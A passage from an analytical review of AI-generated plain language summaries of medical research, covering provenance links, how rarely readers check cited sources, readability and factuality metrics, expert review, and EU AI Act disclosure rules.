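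Ondov and colleagues think the prompt's layout caused the error. The prompt alternated between passages labeled "Original" and "Simple", and the model continued the pattern by writing another pair. The program then stored the whole output as the plain version of sentence 2. Readers would see a precise figure with a link to the researchers' own abstract. If they opened the link, they would find a sentence with no results in it, which would give them good reason to doubt the figure.

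Matching sentences to their sources after the rewrite can cause the same problem. For teams that rewrote whole abstracts at once, the organizers' program matched sentences by their embeddings. When a new sentence had no counterpart in the source, the program attached it to a neighbouring sentence, because the scoring required a match for every sentence. This is reasonable for a contest, but in a reading tool it would link an added sentence to a source that doesn't support it. Leaving that sentence unlinked would be safer.

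### Traceable Text

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested whether links help readers when a summary is wrong. Their links start from individual phrases in the summary, whereas Paper Plain's sidebar linked general questions to passages. The source texts were doctors' notes on patient visits, not research papers.

To make the links, GPT-4 summarized the note for a non-expert, split the summary into the smallest claims it could, and matched each claim to a passage in the note. The program shows the summary and the note side by side, with the linked phrases in light blue. Pointing at a phrase highlights its matching passage, and vice versa. A claim with no match stays plain, a sign that it may have no basis in the note. Holding down a key highlights every passage that the summary covers, so readers can also see what the summary leaves out.

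A link can be useful even when the summary contradicts the source. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The linked line in the note described the patient's hypertension as stable and contained no such request.

Doctors checked 159 links from ten notes and found 129 completely correct (81%), 18 slightly inaccurate and 12 wrong. One of the slightly inaccurate links pointed from "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis that often but not always causes those symptoms. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary itself, and some pointed to only one of two relevant sentences. Correcting a summary of about 150 words and its links took a doctor 10 to 25 minutes.

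Twenty people completed the experiment, most of them from a hospital's council of patients and families. They answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and four about notes whose summaries doctors had checked. They had links for half the questions in each set. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the reader chose all the right ones.

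| Summary | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| Contained errors | 12.5% | 70% |
| Checked by doctors | 75% | 90% |

The improvement for summaries with errors is very large, although each of these percentages comes from only about 40 answers. The difference for the checked summaries was not statistically significant. Links also cut the average time per question from 2.5 minutes to 1.4.

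The 12.5% result is a reason to doubt that putting the original beside a summary is enough. Readers without links still had the note, which was typically only about 300 words long, but they rarely found the relevant line and nearly always got the answer wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky and depended on points where the summary and the note disagreed, so the figure overstates how often errors would mislead people in ordinary reading.

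Links did not change how confident people felt about their answers. Readers who were usually wrong felt about as sure as readers who were usually right, so they had little sense of when they needed to check. In a final session with their own medical notes, only two people used the links mainly to verify the summary. Others used them to navigate the note or understand difficult passages.

It is unclear how well this would work for papers. Finding the right sentence is harder in a paper of several thousand words, so a link could save more effort, but a program would also have more chances to pick the wrong passage. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers overestimate how well the source supports a claim.

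### How often readers open a link

The questions in that experiment gave people a reason to compare the texts, but most people don't compare ordinary chatbot answers with their sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Some answers had numbered citations, and readers could point at a number to see its web address. They did even this for only 9.8% of those answers.

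Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. For each chatbot, the students pointed at or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that in everyday searching, people clicked on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary.

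The way sources are displayed affects whether people look at them more than whether they read them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people wrote short essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in different ways, or not at all. People pointed at the source details about 25 times on average when these were always visible, below the answer or in a sidebar, compared with about four or five times when the details were hidden until the reader acted. Few people in any group clicked through to the original.

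Readers check evidence much more when it is close by and checking it is part of their task. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about claims. They could open two short evidence documents for each claim in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. But a written explanation from the AI made people less thorough. About 56% of those who had one opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. A fluent plain-language summary might discourage checking in the same way.

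### Trust in links that nobody opens

Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they had citations, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. According to their abstract, this was true even when the program had picked the citations at random from other people's questions. But their detailed results show that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). People who checked citations also gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they were already doubtful.

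In *Search Arena*, users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported it. By contrast, users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached. They may have known the research better or read the citations more closely than the typical patient would.

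Links can still help people reject wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared responses to difficult factual questions with and without three links to web pages. Half the responses were wrong. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model.

| Response | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
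| Correct, answer only | 67% | 73% |
| Correct, with an explanation | 78% | 80% |
| Wrong, answer only | 78% | 68% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 83% | 77% |

The links made people somewhat more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But even with links, more than three quarters accepted a wrong answer that came with an explanation, the case most like a summary. When a wrong answer had no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

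Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of this gap may be because more careful people click more. Most of those who opened a source still got the answer wrong, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. Readers given a link to a whole web page have to find the relevant line themselves, whereas a provenance link is supposed to take them to it.

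Highlighting the relevant words risks making readers too trusting. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which colours linked each fact to the matching words in the question. People judged these answers nearly 25% faster, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was correct.

### What a link should open

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of evidence a link might lead to. They had 162 members of the public check AI-generated claims about three popular science articles. About 30% of the claims were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the claim, and the third got a second AI's explanation of whether the claim was correct.

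| Evidence | Time per fact | Correct judgements | Facts accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with AI explanations accepted far too many facts and missed significantly more of the errors. The second AI was prompted to justify each fact, which probably made this worse. For a plain language summary, a link to the researchers' own words is safer than an AI explanation, even if those words are harder to read.

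The paragraphs saved time with little loss of accuracy when the fact was a single detail, such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries of findings, which draw on more of the article, people did best with the whole text, though their advantage over the paragraph group could be due to chance. Many of the errors were obvious, such as naming Canada instead of Scotland. A change from "may reduce" to "reduces" is much easier to miss, even with the right paragraph open.

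A program can show a short passage and still give readers access to the rest of the source. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes citations that open in stages, first showing an excerpt from the cited paper and then evidence from the papers that the excerpt cites. In a laboratory study, people who used these citations corrected AI-generated claims substantially better than people who could only chat with an AI about the papers, with about the same effort.

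## Checking summaries before readers see them

Few readers open a link to check a summary, so publishers that want to catch errors have to look for them before publication. Readability formulas take a fraction of a second but can't distinguish true statements from false ones. An expert needs at least several minutes to compare a summary with its source. Newer automatic checks did well on human-written summaries that researchers had deliberately falsified, but much worse on summaries written by language models, so publishers still depend on expert review. Since August 2026, European Union law has also required a label on some generated text unless a person has reviewed it.

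### Readability formulas

An editor who chooses between summaries by their readability scores can end up publishing a false one. The sentence "The pill may reduce the risk of stroke in people with high blood pressure" has 14 words and 17 syllables. By the Flesch-Kincaid formula, its American school grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × (17 / 14) − 15.59, or about 4.2, which suits a child of nine or ten. The false sentence "The pill stops all strokes" has five one-syllable words and gets a better score of about −1.8, which is below any school grade.

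The formulas aren't very good at measuring ease either. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight of them with readers' ratings of 60 summaries, which August and colleagues had collected for *Know Your Audience*. They also had five language models rate the same summaries. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the readers and 0 means none.

| Method | Correlation with readers' ratings |
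|---|---|
| Language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |

Measured by squared correlation, Flesch-Kincaid accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the best language model accounts for 31%. Yet Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular measure in the 18 research papers on plain language summarization that Cachola and colleagues surveyed.

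One summary in the collection described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the readability formulas put it at college level or above. The disease's long name probably raised the formulas' scores, and they did not account for the explanation that it is "a very serious lung disease", as a language model can. The readers' ratings measure how easy they found the text rather than what they understood.

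A better readability score doesn't guarantee better comprehension. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, the trial by Devane and colleagues, the ChatGPT-assisted summaries scored 63 for reading ease and Cochrane's own scored 50. The usual threshold for plain English lies between those scores, but both groups of readers answered about 89% of the questions correctly. The two sets had almost the same Flesch-Kincaid grades (8.2 and 8.4). Both formulas use only sentence length and syllables, but the reading-ease formula gives relatively more weight to short words.

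### Shared words, and questions with answers

Researchers who develop summarizing systems often compare a generated summary with one written by a person. Scores such as ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words or short phrases the two share.

Suppose the human version reads "The pill may prevent strokes". A generated sentence, "The pill may cause strokes", shares four of its five words, for a score of 80%. "This drug might stop some people having a stroke" is much closer in meaning but shares none of those words. Some programs treat "stroke" and "strokes" as the same word, which would raise its score a little, but the dangerous sentence would still score much higher. These scores also require a human summary for comparison, and a journal that already had one would have less need for the generated version.

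A question-answering check compares facts instead of wording. One program picks a key phrase from the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers. Another program then answers the question from the source. If a summary of the stroke trial said that people took the pill for five years, the question might be "How long did people take the pill?" The answer from the abstract would be two years, and the mismatch would lower the summary's score.

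Questions based on the summary can't reveal that the fainting is missing, because nothing in the summary would prompt a question about it. Some checks therefore use questions based on the source and test whether the summary answers them. This can expose omissions, but a long paper would produce many questions about details no patient needs.

Guo and colleagues tested whether ten automatic scores predicted how well readers did on the multiple-choice questions. Four, including ROUGE and BLEU, measured shared words. Only QAEval, a question-answering check, was a statistically significant predictor. When a summary's QAEval score was one standard deviation higher, readers' test scores were about 4 percentage points higher on average. The difference for ROUGE was practically zero.

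QAEval's lead over the next-best scores is less certain. Two measures of how well the sentences fit together had nearly the same relationship with comprehension and only just missed significance (p = 0.053, against 0.035 for QAEval). The analysis also used only the 459 responses that remained after strict exclusions. These results are a reason to stop relying on word overlap, but they are weak evidence that QAEval is the best replacement.

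### Checking explanations against other sources

Plain language summaries are a particular problem for these checks because they contain definitions and background that aren't in the paper. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had people with biomedical degrees label 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written summaries, mostly of Cochrane reviews. They classified 44% of the sentences as explanations, and about two thirds of those had no matching sentence in the abstract. A check that uses only the abstract could wrongly mark many of these unmatched sentences as errors.

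PlainQAFact deals with this by first classifying each sentence as a restatement of the abstract or an explanation, using a small model that You and Guo trained on the labelled sentences. The program then creates questions from the sentence, as other question-answering checks do. It looks for the answers in the abstract and, if the sentence is an explanation, also in medical textbooks and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. The summary's score is the average over all its sentences.

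In the longer rewrite of the stroke trial, the program should classify the definition of a stroke as an explanation, and checking it against a textbook would show that it is wrong. The other four sentences are mainly restatements, but one adds that the pill thins the blood, which the abstract doesn't support.

But an average can hide a serious mistake. If the four restatements scored 0.9 each and the wrong definition 0.2, the summary would average (4 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 5, or 0.76. A summary with five slightly vague sentences could get the same score. An editor would learn more from the lowest sentence score than from the average.

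The sorting is also uncertain, because the human annotators whose labels trained the program agreed only moderately about which sentences were explanations (kappa 0.43).

You and Guo measured each check's accuracy by how often it scored an accurate summary higher than a false one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares PlainQAFact with QuestEval, an older question-answering check, and with GPT-4o, which judged the summaries directly.

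| Collection | Author of the summaries | PlainQAFact | QuestEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlainFact | People | 96.4% | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| CELLS | People | 93.8% | 66.4% | 99.3% |
| FareBio | Seven language models | 66.1% | 86.4% | 75.7% |

The high figures come from an easy test. GPT-4o created the false summaries in the first two collections by changing every sentence of a human-written summary to make it wrong. Real summaries usually have one or two errors among many correct sentences, and GPT-4o may be unusually good at detecting changes it made itself.

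FareBio looks closer to what a publisher would face, but it provided only 33 false texts, and it labels any sentence traceable to the source as accurate, even if the sentence gets a detail wrong. PlainQAFact's true figure on FareBio could be anywhere from about 49% to 82%. The results don't show that PlainQAFact fails on generated text, but they don't support using it as the only check either.

Adding the textbooks and StatPearls to the abstract helped in checking explanations, the sentences they were meant for. When the researchers tested explanations alone, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. For restatements, accuracy reached 94.8% with just the abstract. Over whole summaries, the extra sources added only about 2 points, and an older check that used only the abstract did equally well on PlainFact. Explanations therefore remain the hardest part of a summary to check automatically, and they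 are also where a lay reader is least likely to notice a mistake.

### Language models as judges

Asking a large model whether a summary is accurate is simpler than building a system like PlainQAFact, and GPT-4o did slightly better in all three collections. But its scores varied far more when You and Guo repeated the test. The same summary might pass one check and fail the next, so a publisher would need to run the check several times.

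How often model judges agree with medical experts depends on the question. In the *ReLay* study, models agreed with most of the medical annotators 91% of the time about whether an abstract supported a claim, but only 60% of the time about whether a summary was biased. Even at the higher rate, the model and the experts would disagree on about two claims in a summary of 20.

The first task is much narrower than a full review. The model was given a claim and an abstract and only had to compare them. It didn't have to check whether the summary had left out something a patient needs.

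### Building checks into the writing

A program can generate a summary in stages and check it along the way, instead of checking it once it is finished. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested such a tool from Sorcero, a company that employs some of the authors. The tool first divides the abstract into parts such as background, methods and results. GPT-3.5 then summarizes each part separately, and finally the tool checks the output with models trained on biomedical text and standard lists of medical terms.

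Two experts rated the tool's summaries of 48 abstracts at 4.55 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant that a summary needed only minimal editing to be a suitable first draft. They didn't rate the published human summaries, so there is no human score to compare this with. The researchers also estimate that about half of American adults could read the tool's summaries, compared with about 10% for summaries by medical writers. That estimate deserves little weight because it is based entirely on readability formulas.

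The built-in checks missed some errors. One of the tool's summaries described COVID-19 as "another type of virus", as if it were separate from the virus that causes it. The medical writers' version had a milder form of the same mistake, calling the virus "the COVID-19 virus".

McMinn and colleagues also list problems they noticed in language models. One model described participants in an obesity survey as participants in a long COVID survey at every temperature setting. Another called a placebo a "fake medicine". Models also tended to put results into the background and methods sections, where the researchers hadn't reported any. Sometimes they added "only" to a number, as in surviving "only" three months, which can make a difference between two groups sound more important than the data justify. The word is easy to miss because the numbers are still correct.

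These models are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the example with "only" is an error of emphasis, which even a perfectly accurate check for wrong names and numbers would miss.

### What expert reviewers compare

Checks can start with the numbers. In *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, reviewers assessed ten summaries by Claude 2, a model from 2023. They judged that three reported the results accurately, four had minor errors, and three had major errors because they gave the wrong total number of participants. Devane and colleagues used ChatGPT with a newer model, and they also had to correct numerical errors in its summaries before their trial.

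The protocol for that trial calls for two experts to independently check the model's draft against a checklist covering content, language, layout and use of terms. They then instruct the model to revise it, for example by adding the treatment's side effects. A reviewer who knows the source can therefore fix an omission that a lay reader would not notice.

The protocol allows up to three rounds of changes, but the reviewers stop early if readability scores change by less than 5% between rounds. This is an odd rule for a process meant to ensure accuracy, because correcting "fainting in 10 people" to "fainting in 30 people" would not change the readability score.

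Checklists also differ in what they leave out. The one that Ágústsdóttir and colleagues used has items for the template, title, key messages, introduction, methods, results, limits of the evidence, date of the evidence, plain language and style. It has no separate item for harms, so a reviewer might pass a summary that described the strokes well but never mentioned the fainting. Adding separate items for harms and unsupported additions would take a reviewer very little time.

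The accuracy scale in the prostate cancer study by Rinderknecht and colleagues relies more on judgement. A summary could lose "nonessential information" and still score 4 out of 5, which counted as good, and the raters had to decide what was essential. Both raters were clinical experts with more than 100 published papers each, and patients might disagree with them about what is essential.

### How much time a generated draft saves

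McMinn and colleagues had ten experienced medical writers produce six first drafts each. The writers worked from the scientific abstract alone for two drafts, from the abstract and a ChatGPT draft for one, and from the abstract and a draft by the Sorcero tool for three. Other medical publication professionals then rated accuracy and family doctors rated clarity, both from 1 to 5, without knowing how the writers had produced each summary.

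| Starting point | Summaries | Average time | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | 20 | 165 minutes | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT draft | 10 | 115 minutes | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Sorcero draft | 30 | 98 minutes | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Starting from the tool's draft saved 67 minutes, or about 41%. Starting from ChatGPT's draft saved 50 minutes. That difference was not statistically significant, but a study of only ten summaries could easily have missed a real one. Accuracy was higher with either kind of draft than without one, so saving time did not reduce quality.

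The results show that the researchers' purpose-built tool had an advantage over ordinary ChatGPT in speed and effort, but they don't support the researchers' conclusion that it also improved quality. After the writers revised the drafts, those that began with ChatGPT scored slightly higher for accuracy and clarity, even though the ChatGPT prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary at a sixth-grade level.

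The comparison with unaided writing also has weaknesses. The researchers asked for 400 to 500 words when the writers had only the abstract but set no target for the revisions, so some of the time saved could come from shorter texts. The writers also reported their own times, and all the texts were first drafts, which a company or journal would normally review again.

*Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a study of leaflets about jaw disorders, found a larger time saving. Clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet and 5.1 minutes to review a model's version, a saving of 72%, and the reviewed texts were as accurate as the clinicians' own. Reviewing a summary of a trial should take longer than reviewing a leaflet of general advice, because the reviewer has to find each number in the source. Even for short medical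 notes, the doctors in the *Traceable Text* study needed at least 10 minutes to correct a summary and its links.

A generated draft probably saves time, but how much depends on how carefully someone checks it. Devane and colleagues call for a formal study of the time and resources involved. If reviewers spend less time because a fluent draft looks finished, part of the apparent saving comes from checking less carefully.

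### Rules on lay summaries and generated text

Rinderknecht and colleagues note that the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires companies that run drug trials to provide the results in a form that laypeople can understand. According to *Plain Language Summaries*, a blog post by the software vendor BP Logix, all active trials in the EU have come under the regulation since January 2025, and a summary is due within 12 months of the end of a trial, or six months for trials in children. The requirement covers the trial's results, not journal papers about the trial, so a published paper may still have no plain language summary.

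The drug industry has voluntary guidance on using language models for this work. In *Considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a working group from more than 15 organisations recommends that people guide, review and revise generated drafts, and describes AI as a complement to human writing, not a replacement. The full guidance, from the non-profit CISCRP (2025), warns that too little human oversight can lead to inaccuracies.

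A different law, the EU's AI Act, covers disclosure. The duties in its Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in its post *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) that a late amendment postponed only a few of them.

One of the postponed duties requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text in a way that software can detect. The mark needn't be visible to readers. For systems already on the market before August, the deadline was 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

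The duty that matters more to readers falls on the publisher. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* reports that the Commission's guidelines count public health and scientific developments open to public debate as matters of public interest. A summary of a drug trial on a journal's website would probably qualify. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

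According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the exception to labelling applies only if a reviewer examines the substance of the text and checks the facts, and the public can identify the person or organisation with editorial responsibility. A quick look or an automated check doesn't count, so a high score from PlainQAFact or a model judge would not remove the need for a label.

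If an editor checks a generated summary of the stroke trial against the paper, changes "lowers" to "may lower", adds the missing mention of fainting and approves the result, the journal can publish it without a label. If the editor then has a model rewrite the approved text for social media and posts the new version unread, that version needs a label, because any material change by AI after approval cancels the exception, according to Stephenson Harwood. Summaries that a program writes when a reader clicks would probably need a label too, since nobody could have reviewed them first.

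The guidelines are not binding, although the law is. In July the European Commission (2026) said they would apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. By early November, its website described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

The exception depends on whether someone reviewed the text, and a careless reviewer could still approve a misleading summary. The exception also means readers won't always know a model wrote the first draft.

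When a patient pastes an abstract into a chatbot, nobody checks the summary against the paper before the patient reads it. The provider does have to make clear that the patient is dealing with an AI system.

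## Whether a summary can take the place of the paper

If nobody has checked a generated summary, only its reader can catch the mistakes, and the reader needs the paper to compare it with. This is the main reason generated text should accompany a paper rather than replace it. The argument is strong for text that comes straight from a chatbot or search engine, and weaker for a summary that an expert has compared with the paper. It also has a practical weakness, because few people open the sources under the AI summaries they read.

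### The steps of the argument

The argument needs five claims:

1. Generated text is sometimes wrong.
2. A lay reader can't see the error from the summary alone.
3. The paper contains details that no summary keeps.
4. Easy text makes readers confident, so they see less need to check.
5. A reader who has the paper will look at it, and will understand enough to find the error or the missing detail.

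The last claim is easy to overlook, but if it is false, having the paper doesn't protect anyone.

The claim about missing details is the safest, since anything much shorter than a paper has to leave things out, however good the model. Many of the most important details, such as the fainting in the invented stroke trial, would fit in a summary. Others matter only to certain readers, and no writer can anticipate every reader's questions. A patient with kidney disease, for example, might want to know whether the researchers excluded people with that condition.

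### Errors in Google's health summaries

Current models still make mistakes, but how often depends on the task. When specialists compared recent summaries with the original papers, they found few invented claims and somewhat more omissions. Models seem to do much worse when they have to choose their own sources, as Google's Gemini does when it writes the AI Overviews in the company's search results.

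Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an overview for 96% of them. GPT-4.1 scored the overviews against criteria that doctors had already written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content and 11% for errors. But in 2,065 cases the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of those overviews made at least one such claim.

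Many statements also had no support in the pages they cited. After correcting for their checking program's errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that a cited page supported 57% of the statements they could check (confidence interval 45% to 69%). When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports another study, in which only about one claim in nine lacked support. Harder questions may explain part of the difference, since statements in the health study were supported less often when the questions were more complex.

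These results probably exaggerate the risk for a patient who gives a chatbot a paper to summarize, because the model doesn't have to find sources. The study's questions were also longer than most searches, and its marking criteria were designed for longer answers. Still, omissions outnumbered false statements in this study too.

Overviews whose sources supported their statements well scored no better for accuracy and completeness than overviews whose sources supported them poorly, and overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest. Gemini may write some answers from what it learned in training and add the links afterwards. A link is therefore poor evidence that a general health answer is right. It is more useful under a summary of one paper, where the reader wants to know what that paper found.

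Individual errors can be serious. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes a January 2026 investigation in which The Guardian showed overviews to health charities and medical experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

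Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful. Both sides could be right, because a newspaper's selection of bad overviews can't show how common they are. Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site* reports that Google later removed some health overviews.

### What readers can notice for themselves

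A patient with pancreatic cancer would have little reason to question mistaken advice to avoid fatty food, because it sounds like ordinary healthy eating. A better model would make such mistakes less often, but they would be no easier to spot.

Readers can sometimes tell that something is wrong without opening a source. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (an extract from a web page), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. The Guardian also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary. Readers who notice a contradiction have reason to be careful, but they still don't know which version to believe. People who read only one answer won't see the contradiction, which is one reason why van Kolfschooten and Gross (2025), in *Invisible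 prescribers*, worry about a single confident answer replacing a list of links.

In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. The poll didn't test whether they could tell the difference.

Experiments on the easiness effect support the claim that easy text makes people confident, but surveys suggest that this confidence has limits. Healthcare Dive reports that in a Pew Research Center survey, more than 40% of people who rated chatbots' health information called it easy to understand, but only 18% called it extremely or very accurate. People who use AI for health trust it more. In an earlier poll by KFF (2026), 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted AI tools at least a fair amount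 to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Part of that gap must come from people avoiding AI because they distrust it.

### The case for a summary on its own

Access to the original paper doesn't protect patients from a summary's errors if they can't follow the paper. In the *Traceable Text* experiment, readers without links rarely caught errors in a summary, even with a short medical note beside it. A research paper is many times longer than such a note and usually harder to read. Other patients can read only the abstract because the paper is behind a paywall.

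People have also read human-written summaries without the original papers for years. The Publication Plan's *Plain language summaries and patient involvement in publications* (2022) describes those produced by Future Science Group, a medical journal publisher, as "standalone, full-length summaries of original articles". Human writers are not a reliable safeguard either, since ChatGPT-4o described the limits of the evidence better than Cochrane's published summaries did. If a human summary is good enough to read alone, it seems inconsistent to reject an equally accurate one because a model wrote it.

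The paper isn't a perfect standard either, since many abstracts contain spin. An expert reviewer could correct that spin in the summary, which would make the summary less misleading than the abstract.

Finally, many patients would read nothing without a summary. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) warns about harm but also lists benefits, including plain explanations at any hour and better access for people who face language or literacy barriers. KFF found that 19% of Americans who had used AI for health gave being unable to afford a doctor's visit as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these people, a summary that gets the main points right may be more useful than a paper they won't read.

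These are good reasons to publish checked summaries, but most of them don't apply to unchecked ones. An editor who approves a standalone summary can compare it with the paper, and readers know whom to hold responsible. A summary that a chatbot writes for one patient has no such editor. Paywalls are also as much a reason to make papers free as to replace them with summaries.

### Patients who still wanted the article

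Some patients want both the summary and the paper. For *Lay summaries of open access journal articles* (2014), Nunn and Pinfield interviewed six members of patient groups and six people who worked for open-access publishers, research archives or medical research funders. Most of the professionals thought technical language was the main barrier for the public. The patient-group members pointed to paywalls, and some had taught themselves to read papers quickly by focusing on sections such as the introduction and results.

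The lay participants disagreed about summaries. One found it hard to concentrate for long and wanted a short version. Others worried about the summary writer's biases and preferred the full article. One of them thought summaries were patronising and not much more useful than abstracts. Another followed a website where a fellow patient supplemented lymphoma papers with lay explanations and linked to the originals.

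Nunn and Pinfield conclude that both groups saw summaries as a complement to the full article, not an alternative. They add that a summary of a paywalled paper might just frustrate readers. But six people can't represent patients in general, and these six were experienced readers of medical research. The interviews took place in 2013, long before anyone could ask a chatbot to explain a paragraph. People who want the full article are probably a minority, as they were in most of August and colleagues' experiments, but they may include patients with a great deal at stake.

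### How often people open the sources

AI is now a common source of health information in the United States. In February and March 2026, KFF found that 32% of adults had used it for this purpose in the past year, compared with 68% who had used a search engine and 80% who had asked a health professional. By May, 29% were using AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Most of these users may not have been reading about research. The closest use to that in the earlier poll was understanding and comparing treatments, which 19% of adults had done with AI.

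Many more people see generated text without asking for it. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of adults said in February 2026 that they read the summaries at the top of search results. Two studies of browsing suggest that few readers go on to the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 American adults in March 2025. In an early 2026 experiment, Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026) used a browser extension to hide the overviews from 374 people and left them visible to 396 others.

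| Measure | Without an AI summary | With an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a click on an ordinary result (Pew Research Center) | 15% | 8% |
| Visits with a click on a source in the summary (Pew Research Center) | – | 1% |
| Visits that ended the browsing session (Pew Research Center) | 16% | 26% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search (Agarwal and Sen) | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Searches with no such click (Agarwal and Sen) | 54% | 72% |

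The experiment is better evidence than Pew's data that the summaries cause the drop in clicks. In Pew's data, summaries appeared more often for long searches and questions, and people may click less after those even without a summary. Agarwal and Sen hid overviews from people chosen at random and counted only searches that would have triggered an overview. People whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches, and almost nobody noticed what had changed.

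The 1% figure may be too low. Pew recorded at most three sources from each summary and collected them in April, after the searches had taken place, so it would have missed some clicks. In the experiment, 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one outside website, not counting advertisements. That includes clicks on ordinary results, so at most 28% led to a cited source.

Both studies covered every kind of search, and people may check more carefully when a search is about their health. Medical Economics describes a survey in which 65% of people who had seen AI summaries said they usually clicked through to trusted websites. The gap between 65% and 1% is so large that people probably overestimate how often they check.

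Readers who click on an overview's sources may still not reach the research, because those sources are often written for laypeople too. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews favoured commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Search Engine Journal reports a study of 50,807 German health searches in which YouTube was the most cited site.

All this weakens the claim that readers will use the paper, but it doesn't make an unchecked summary safer. It also matters whether everyone gets the same text. If 1,000 people read one published summary and 1% open the paper, ten people could find a mistake, and the publisher can correct it for everyone. If a chatbot writes a separate summary for each of them, 990 summaries go unchecked. Readers who find an error also need somewhere to report it. According to Menczer, users have no channel for reporting harm from AI health guidance, and no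 record of it exists outside the company's platform. Nobody can therefore say how many people these errors have hurt.

### Summaries that could stand alone

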